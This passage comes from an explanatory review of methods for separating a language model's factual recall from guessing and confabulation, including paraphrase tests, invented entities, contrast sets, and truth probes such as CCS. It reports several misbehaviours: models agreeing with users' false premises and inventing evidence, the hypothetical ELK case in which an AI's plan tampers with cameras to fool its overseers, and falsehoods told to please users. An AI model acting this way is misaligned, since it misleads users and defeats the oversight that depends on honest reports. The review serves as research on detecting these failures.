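This cut the gap between the matched models to less than one point on each test set. Translation can lose information, so the two sets of models may not have learned exactly the same facts, and the true gap may not be zero.

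Paraphrasing only the correct option raised accuracy by about 8 points for the smallest models and 14 for the larger ones. Janeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing. But an option with six wordings has six chances to get a high score, so some of the rise would occur even without any relevant knowledge in the model. Paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points, which is consistent with this effect of extra wordings. ParaEval avoids the problem by treating all the options alike.

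Other studies still report large effects. Janeiro and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that formatting alone can change scores by up to 76 points, and a 2026 benchmark, Brittlebench, on which rewording lowers leading models' scores by up to 12%. Both figures are maximums, and scoring may account for part of the effects. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports significant gains in many models from changing specific prompt features, such as word forms, even after controlling for length and vocabulary variety. Weaker models are probably more sensitive. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), small models became more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases when they trained on more text. Wording can also make a model more likely to answer YES regardless of the correct answer.

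### Comparing the gap with the spread

If a broad question and a narrow question get different answers, the cause could be scope or wording. A better test uses several paraphrases of each question, covers the same facts and grades all the answers in the same way. A gap between the average scores for broad and narrow questions is evidence that scope matters only if it is clearly larger than the variation among paraphrases would produce by itself.

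With m paraphrases of each question, and standard deviations s_b for the broad scores and s_n for the narrow ones, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √((s_b² + s_n²) / m)

Suppose the broad questions ask for an account of a band's first gig, and the narrow ones ask only for the venue. The table gives invented percentages of venues that two models get right with each wording.

| Model | Six broad wordings | Six narrow wordings | Gap between averages | Standard error |
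|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 55, 58, 59, 61, 63 | 63, 65, 66, 69, 71, 74 | 10 | 2.3 |
| B | 49, 52, 56, 60, 63, 68 | 54, 55, 58, 66, 69, 70 | 4 | 4.1 |

Model A's gap is more than four times its standard error, so differences in wording are unlikely to explain it, though the model might still be guessing better from the narrow questions. Model B's gap is smaller than its standard error and could easily come from wording alone. But comparing only the worst broad wording with the best narrow one would show a gain of 22 points for model A and 21 for model B.

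Even for model A, one wording of each question wouldn't be enough. Two paraphrases of the same question typically differ by about √2 × 4, or 5.7 points, so a single 10-point difference is less than twice the typical difference from wording alone.

The same comparison works for a single fact. Suppose a model names the Boardwalk in response to all six narrow wordings and none of the six broad ones. If scope made no difference and six of the 12 wordings worked, the chance that all six would be narrow is 1 in 924. If four narrow wordings and two broad ones worked instead, the chance of a split at least that favourable to the narrow question would be about 28%, so the result would be only weak evidence that the narrower scope helped.

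## Telling recall from guessing and confabulation

If a model names the Boardwalk in reply to all six narrow wordings of a question and none of the six broad ones, the narrower scope probably made the difference. But that doesn't show that the model recalled the fact. A model can answer a narrow question with something it never stored if the question contains the answer, makes the answer easy to guess, assumes something false, or demands a detail the model lacks.

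### Questions that contain the answer

A model can answer "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk?" correctly just by agreeing. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) measured this tendency to agree in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They phrased each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge as five requests, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. Models agreed with a claim more often when the request assumed it more strongly, whether the claim was true or false.

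When a model agrees with a user's claim and the claim is true, the agreement looks like knowledge. Suppose a user asks where Oasis first played, gets the wrong venue, then asks "Wasn't it the Boardwalk?" and gets a yes. If the model also answers yes to "Wasn't it the Haçienda?", its first yes is not evidence that it had stored the fact.

### Questions that make the answer guessable

Given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may continue with "Sweden" because it has stored where the author was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to argue that researchers shouldn't treat every correct completion as recall. Their method, PRISM, collects examples of four scenarios for a particular model:

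| Scenario | What produces the next word | How PRISM finds examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | The ordinary flow of the text, with no fact required | Wikipedia sentences cut off before a word that isn't a name or number |
| Guesswork | A choice among answers of the right type, such as cities | Real subjects, with an answer that doesn't hold up across paraphrases |
| Heuristic recall | A surface cue, such as a Swedish-sounding name | Invented subjects, with an answer that holds up across paraphrases and matches one known bias |
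| Exact recall | The stored fact | Well-known subjects, with a correct answer that holds up across paraphrases and matches no known bias |

The researchers count an answer as consistent if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. They also check for three biases: the answer overlaps with the subject's name, the name suggests a nationality or language, or the prompt's wording makes that answer likely whoever the subject is (for example, "was born in" may make London likely). They can't observe directly whether a model has memorised a fact, so they use the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy.

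A model's guess can look convincingly like recall. PRISM's heuristic examples include 8,352 completions about invented subjects for which GPT-2 XL's answer stayed consistent across paraphrases, and 9,224 for Llama 2 13B. These answers must be guesses, because no model can have stored the birthplace of a person who doesn't exist.

Saynova and colleagues then applied two methods that others had used to study how models retrieve facts. Causal tracing scrambles the model's representation of the subject, restores one part of the network's activity at a time, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The other method is the one Geva and colleagues used, which blocks attention between parts of the sentence. The results for GPT-2 XL differed between scenarios:

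| Scenario | Where restoring activity mattered most | Fall in the answer's probability when attention to the subject was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Final token, late layers | 7% |
| Guesswork | Final token, late layers | 40% |
| Heuristic recall | No particular place | Little or none |
| Exact recall | Last token of the subject, middle layers | 80% |

Only exact recall clearly fits the standard account, in which the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristic recall and guesswork in roughly equal numbers, the average result looked like exact recall. Earlier studies may have averaged over such a mixture. Much of this research relies on a set of 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these probably involved heuristics, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure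 that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. They still consider Geva's main conclusions largely valid.

A small classifier could identify the scenario from the causal tracing results 72–78% of the time, where chance would be 25%. This suggests that recall and guessing differ inside the network, but some of the difference may come from how familiar the names are, since all of PRISM's heuristic examples involve invented subjects and all of its exact examples involve well-known ones. The method also can't settle the Lindgren case. If the name filter flags "Astrid Lindgren" as a cue to Sweden, PRISM leaves her out of exact recall, even if the model knows her biography well. The researchers add that their filters miss some biases.

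### Questions with a false premise

The question "On what date did Oasis make their debut at the Haçienda?" has no correct answer, because Oasis debuted at the Boardwalk. If a model replies "3 October 1991", that date can't have come from a stored fact.

In the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues, models with reasoning switched on failed to dispute between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of false claims, averaged over all five kinds of request. GPT-5 Mini failed to dispute 32%. When the request demanded an article supporting the claim, failure rates rose to between 37% and 70%.

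These failures don't all come from missing knowledge, since a model may write the article because the user asked for it. The researchers read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 43% of cases, the model's reasoning included only favourable information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and about 12% of the failures involved invented evidence. Small errors early in the reasoning often carried through to the answer, as with the false facts that Gekhman and colleagues found in Gemini's thinking.

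Questions about things that don't exist give a cleaner test, because any information in the answer must be made up. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, recombined parts of real names to create more than 60,000 terms and entities, such as "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that didn't appear in a collection of web pages, books and academic papers containing over 2.3 trillion tokens. The table shows how often models treated an invented entity as real when asked different questions about it:

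| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-OSS rarely claimed that an invented entity existed when asked directly, but when asked where it was or where it took place, the model usually gave a location, which it could not have stored. The narrowness of the question alone doesn't explain this, because most of the models confabulated more often when asked what an invented term meant than when asked for a date, perhaps because a definition leaves more room for a plausible answer. The date, place and meaning questions all assume that the thing exists.

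Llama's low rates partly reflect general caution, since it also declined more questions about real things. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the opposite pattern in an audit of a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model confabulated answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises and declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. A Gemma model of similar size confabulated about 43 percentage points less often.

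All the models in the table came out before 2026, so newer ones may do better. Jung and Gonen also noticed that chat products with web search often recognise that a name is invented when the search finds nothing. They expect search to help less with rare names, because it may return a few results that the model then misuses.

### Questions that demand a missing detail

A narrow question can have a correct answer that the model can't supply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

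Models can invent several details at once. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or year right. A broad question about his career would have let them leave the dissertation out.

Code often requires this kind of detail because a program must name the exact software packages it uses. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that 3.6% of the packages named by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.0% of those named by GPT-5.4-mini didn't exist, with three other models in between. The best model in a comparable 2024 study also had a rate of 3.6%.

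#### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Chat models learn in training to decline some questions they can't answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how this works in Gemma 2. They classed a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into simpler components, and found some components that were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name component, and "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name one.

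The researchers changed these components while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the component for unknown names raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and removing it from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the component for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

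In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Components that promote an "I can't answer" reply appear to be active by default when the model talks to a user, and familiar names suppress them. Claude declined to say what sport "Michael Batkin" plays because the name was unfamiliar. When the researchers artificially activated the components for known names, it named a seemingly random sport.

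The same thing can happen without intervention. Claude was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and chose a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Several of the components for known names were active for Karpathy, and suppressing them eventually led the model to decline. It seems to have recognised his name but been unable to recall any of his papers.

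Narrow questions about famous subjects may therefore be especially likely to produce confabulations. Even if a model has stored only the singer's name, the name "Oasis" could suppress a refusal whether the user asks who the singer was or asks for the fourth song at the band's first gig.

The Anthropic researchers warn that they have found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the components far beyond their normal range, and activating the ones for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude decline a question about Michael Jordan. A model can also refuse a question when it knows the answer. In a follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, having the model play a child strengthened its "I don't know" component for a question it could normally answer.

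#### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because standard tests reward it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average and declining scores 0. Even guessing a birthday at random, with p = 1/365, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

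Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 50% sure would lose 4 points on average by answering, so it should decline.

They also argue that pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes, because facts like birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

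The scoring argument shows that training a model to do well on these tests encourages guessing, but not how much confabulation this causes. Llama and Gemma are judged on many of the same benchmarks, yet their confabulation rates on invented entities differ enormously. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that scoring encourages guessing but adds other causes, including training on human ratings that reward confident answers, correct or not. Better scoring would encourage a model to decline when it is unsure, but the Karpathy example suggests that the model would still have to distinguish knowing a person's name from knowing their work.

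In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested two predictions of the scoring argument, that models will usually guess when a question lacks essential information and that their wording won't reveal the guess. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

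| Question | Correct | Wrong | Asked for clarification or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% |
| Subject removed | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

The models usually answered, and three-quarters of their wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think". Hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results fit the scoring argument, but the study can't rule out other explanations because it didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules.

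Almost a third of the incomplete questions were still answered correctly, even though they left out the subject. Some evidently contained enough clues to guess the answer, so a correct answer to the complete version is weak evidence of recall. The study varies how specific a question is, but both versions ask for a single fact, so it doesn't compare broad questions with narrow ones.

*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 370,000 questions put to GPT-4o by how many of each question's paraphrases got wrong answers. Questions that lacked specificity had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a higher-risk group, and excessively detailed questions had 1.3 times the odds. These are mostly correlations, and hard questions may tend to be worded in certain ways.

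### What each check can rule out

#### Invented twins

An invented twin keeps the wording of a question but replaces the subject with one that doesn't exist. "Which Manchester club hosted the first Oasis gig?" might become "Which Manchester club hosted the first gig by the Tin Meridians?" The twin can show how often the model says "the Boardwalk", the correct answer for Oasis, when it has nothing to recall. If the model names the Boardwalk for 20% of invented bands and in 95% of its answers about Oasis, the 20% estimates the guess baseline, which is how often a model reaches the right answer without knowing the fact.

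The estimate will be too low if the model declines to answer about the twin because the name is unfamiliar, but guesses when it sees "Oasis". Telling the model to give its best guess in both cases would reduce this problem. Twins should work better for obscure subjects. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found a correlation of 0.76 between how often models declined questions about invented names and about rare real names, but only 0.32 between invented names and common real ones.

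The invented name also has to give the same hints as the real one. An invented name for comparison with Astrid Lindgren should sound Swedish, because "John Smith" would make Sweden seem harder to guess from her name than it is.

#### A model that cannot know the fact

If a model correctly answers a question about an event that happened after its training ended, it must have guessed or inferred the answer, or read it in the question. To serve as a baseline, this model must be about as good at guessing as the one under test, because a weaker model may miss clues that a stronger one would use.

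One solution is to test the same model on similar questions about events after its training ended. An Oasis gig in 1991 is too early for this test, but the questions could be about Manchester bands that formed after that date. Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after their models' training data ended to check the components that respond to known and unknown names. They acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training text anyway. Newer bands may also play at different clubs, which would change how easy the venue is to guess.

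#### Agreement across samples

Asking a model for Kalai's birthday several times shows that it is guessing, because it gives a different date each time. This method misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

Suppose the correct answer is the Boardwalk, but a model names the Haçienda in 70% of its answers and the Boardwalk in the other 30%. A majority vote is then wrong 90% of the time with nine samples and 98% with 25, because more samples give a better estimate of which answer the model favours, even when that answer is false. Small models may often be in this position. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) found that, on questions such models could sometimes answer correctly, an average of 81% of their answers were wrong.

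Lowering the temperature also increases agreement, without changing what the model has stored.

Paraphrasing the question makes the test harder to pass, but it doesn't remove a bias that every wording triggers. Models gave stable answers about PRISM's invented subjects because each paraphrase contained the same suggestive name or favoured the same answer. Checking an answer against other models has a similar weakness, since they learn from much of the same text. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding requests designed to elicit fabrications, some involving nonexistent packages. Thirty-three of the requests led at least 16 of the models to fabricate, and 11 led all of them to.

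Even a stable wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *HACK* (2025) classifies wrong answers by how certain the model is and whether it holds the correct knowledge, and finds that a model can be certain of a wrong answer despite having that knowledge.

#### Outside verification

Only a reliable outside source can show whether an answer is true. The check has to cover the question's premise and every detail in the reply, not just the venue. It also has to cover refusals. Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies in which models declined to answer questions about invented things, and 11 contained false claims about related subjects.

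A source can confirm that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but not how the model arrived at the name. A verified answer is evidence of recall only if it appears more often than the guess baseline predicts.

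## Contrast sets and contrast pairs

A contrast set is a group of test items edited slightly so that the right answer changes. For example, one question might ask whether Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, and another whether they played it at the Haçienda. A contrast pair is one statement given to a model twice, once marked true and once marked false, so that researchers can look for a difference in the model's internal activations.

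### Editing a question so that the answer changes

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* because ordinary tests often contain patterns that let a model score well without the skill being tested. In DROP, a test of counting and arithmetic on short passages, the most common answer to "How many...?" questions is 2. Collecting more questions in the same way repeats the pattern.

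The researchers instead edited existing test items by hand. In one negative film review, they made a promising premise perfect and a failed connection with the audience a deep one, so that the review became positive. They did this for ten tests and ran a leading model of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten, by 5 to 26 points, with the largest fall on DROP. For four of the tests, the researchers also answered a sample of the items themselves:

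| Test | Model, original items | Model, edited items | Model right on the whole set | People, original items | People, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Arguments for or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who or what a passage refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Applying a passage to a new situation (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

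People lost much less than the models did, so the models' losses weren't just due to harder items. Quoref is a partial exception, because people lost nearly 7 points there. This suggests that almost half of the model's 15-point drop could come from harder or faulty items.

The column for whole sets gives what Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. Scores are low partly because one wrong answer fails the whole set, as with WikiProfile's rule that a model must pass all four questions. Each film review has one edited version. If errors on the two were unrelated, the model would get both right 79% of the time (0.938 × 0.842), which is about its actual score. For this test, the fall in accuracy from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones is more informative.

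Most of these tests put the necessary information in the prompt, so they don't measure stored facts, and today's models would probably do much better on them. But the same weakness affects questions about stored facts, because a shortcut can produce a right answer to one question and a wrong one after a small edit. A contrast set for the Oasis fact could look like this:

| Question | Right answer | Always says yes | Says yes if the Boardwalk appears | Recalls both events |
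|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did Oasis play their first gig at the Haçienda? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Did Alan McGee discover Oasis at the Boardwalk? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The third question detects a model that links Oasis with the Boardwalk but hasn't stored what happened there. A wrong answer could also mean the model hasn't stored the fact that McGee discovered the band at King Tut's. A model that answers at random gets all three right one time in eight, so a single pass is fairly weak evidence. Gardner and colleagues point out more generally that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one, since nobody can write every possible edit.

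Contrast sets also catch a model that always gives the most common answer, which consistency across paraphrases can't do.

### What the model holds and what a person would say

A contrast set depends on the model's answers, and its writer must already know the right ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which neither the model's answers nor the writer's knowledge is enough. Suppose a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions that lead to footage people like. Some actions produce good footage only because they tamper with the cameras. The model may have information that the cameras are no longer reliable, but nobody can tell this from the footage it predicts.

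One could train a reader, a program that answers questions about the model's activations, using cases where people know the answers. A reader that reports what the model holds would do well in training, but so would one that predicts what a person would say after watching the footage, because both give the same answers in the training cases. Their answers differ when the footage misleads people, but people can't supply the right labels in those cases. An article on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that training therefore doesn't favor either reader. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, where the problem originated, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

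The same thing could happen with a fact about a band. Suppose most fans wrongly believed that Oasis made their debut at the Haçienda, and so did the people labelling the training data. A reader that had learned to predict people's answers would output the Haçienda even if the model's weights stored the correct answer, the Boardwalk.

### Contrast-Consistent Search, step by step

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using human labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), searches a model's activations for something with the logical consistency of truth, so that if "yes" is the true answer to a question, "no" is false.

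The researchers first turn each question into a contrast pair. For the Oasis fact, x⁺ is "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk? Yes" and x⁻ is the same text ending in "No". They run both through the model without changing its weights and save the hidden state of each text's last token.

The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers average the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. The invented example below follows a single number from the hidden state, which averages 5 across the "Yes" texts and −5 across the "No" texts.

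| Text | True or false | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gig at the Boardwalk? Yes | True | 6 | 1 |
| First gig at the Haçienda? Yes | False | 4 | −1 |
| First gig at the Boardwalk? No | False | −6 | −1 |
| First gig at the Haçienda? No | True | −4 | 1 |

Before this step, the number mostly tracks the last word. Afterwards, it separates true from false.

Next comes a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a normalised hidden state and squeezes it into a value p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

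L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises inconsistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could meet that condition by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises indecision. It is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
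|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the first pair this gives 0.85, which counts as a yes. But swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05, so training can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe couldn't score below 50%. They also outline a way to choose the assignment without labels.

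They compared CCS with ordinary prompting on ten datasets. The averages below cover five models and leave out a sixth, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's more probable answer | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| The same, adjusted so that the model chooses each answer half the time | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
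| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| A probe trained on the right answers | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS is therefore 4 points more accurate than well-adjusted prompting and depends about half as much on wording. The probe trained on labelled answers shows that the activations contain much more information than CCS finds. On GPT-J, the only purely left-to-right model in the comparison, CCS raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.7%.

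The result most relevant to latent knowledge comes from a test of misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, hoping the models would keep answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS could still use the model's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model's own answers had become worse.

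This is weak evidence about how models recall facts such as the Boardwalk. In most of the datasets, the model classifies text in the prompt, such as a film review or a news story, so a high score doesn't require recall.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could output 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. Using a slightly corrected version of the loss, they also proved that any probe has a counterpart with the same loss that predicts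 an entirely different property.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a weighted sum of activations could count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. Accuracy at predicting whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods that look for the main division in the data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also predicted it with high accuracy.

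In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like the problem Christiano and colleagues described. But the prompt also stated that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, so her opinion was a very good guide to the next word. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

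A third experiment gave Alice a bias without stating her opinion on the text being classified. In the prompt's opening examples, she classified texts by topic correctly, except for those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers for companies but remained accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly still gave the right topic.

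Probes trained on labelled answers worked well throughout, so the distractions hadn't erased the information from the activations. But nothing in the CCS loss selects that information over a more prominent feature. The loss may not contribute much to CCS's performance either. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons showing that principal component analysis on the same contrast pairs was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

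Later work fixes some problems with CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, rewrote it as an equation with an exact solution, which gives similar accuracy without depending on random starting values. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to reduce the effect of distractions such as "Banana". This helps when the distraction divides the data into clear groups, but it can't separate what the model knows from what a character in the prompt believes.

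*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) replaces the probe with a search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which performed about as well as one trained with human labels. That result doesn't show that the method would find the truth where people are wrong. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), methods of this kind, including CCS, can still follow a feature more prominent than truth, such as a statement's political leaning.

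### Statements that contain "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes on simple negations, using activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on labelled statements about other topics classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, below chance. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to 53–60%.

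CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann made contrast pairs from statements and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. At one layer, the average output was 0.99 for the original statements and 0.01 for the negated ones. The probe had learned to detect "not", a difference that normalisation is supposed to remove.

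Their choice of probe may have contributed. Subtracting each half's average forces a linear probe to give the two halves the same average raw score. The reported figures come from a nonlinear probe, which can use other differences between the halves, such as their spread. However, Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results from the other versions they tried.

They also argue that consistency can't isolate truth even in principle. The probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its opposite add up to 1, just as they do for truth. A probe that found this property would satisfy the loss but miss a true statement that few people believe.

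The below-chance scores may have a fairly simple explanation. A probe might register whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France. It would then score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, and get every negated statement wrong. *Truth is Universal* (2024) gives a more detailed account based on truth directions. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a truth direction is one along which true and false statements separate. In this account, one direction points from false to true for all statements, and a second does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, but training on negated statements as well makes it possible to separate them.

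Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the result depends on the layer. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, using affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". At layers 4 to 10, these probes had an AUC of about 0 on the negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. From the middle layers onwards, probes trained the same way worked well on both affirmative and negated statements. The reversing direction dominated in early layers and faded in later ones. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* used, the two directions were about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

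The model matters too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and argues that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) includes a baseline classifier that uses only the words of a statement, not the model's activations. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, it got 0% right on statements that one number is smaller. Published truth probes scored 7% on the same test with Llama 2 13B and 55% with Llama 2 70B. The 55% score is far above what the wording alone would give, even though it looks like guessing.

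### Whether truth directions generalise

A truth direction would be most useful if it worked on questions unlike those used to find it. Poulis and colleagues tested this by building harder statements from the same facts about cities. Probes trained on single facts also worked for negations and for two facts joined by "and". They mostly failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUC of 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations carried information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction.

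The prompt also had a large effect. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without it, and probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. The question also helped probes trained on two-step sums generalise to the simple facts, where they worked poorly without it but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with it.

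*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain text fell to chance at some middle layers of a Llama model when the same kind of statement appeared in a chat format, though it still worked at deeper layers. So if a probe finds the Boardwalk in a model's activations after a narrow prompt but not after a broad one, the broad prompt may have changed the direction the probe relies on without removing the information. A fair comparison would require training and testing the probe under both prompts. The researchers also warn that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

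Changes of style seem to do less harm. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that, in medical questions, switching between formal and everyday language leaves the truth direction largely intact, but that negation and a change of source material cause failures.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile such results. Models may have some truth directions that work across many kinds of statement and others that work in only one domain, so how well a probe generalises would depend on which it finds. Post-training also rearranges these directions, moving falsehoods told to please a user further from other kinds of falsehood. The researchers recommend training probes on data that is as varied as possible, but accept that the probes could still miss a new kind of deception.

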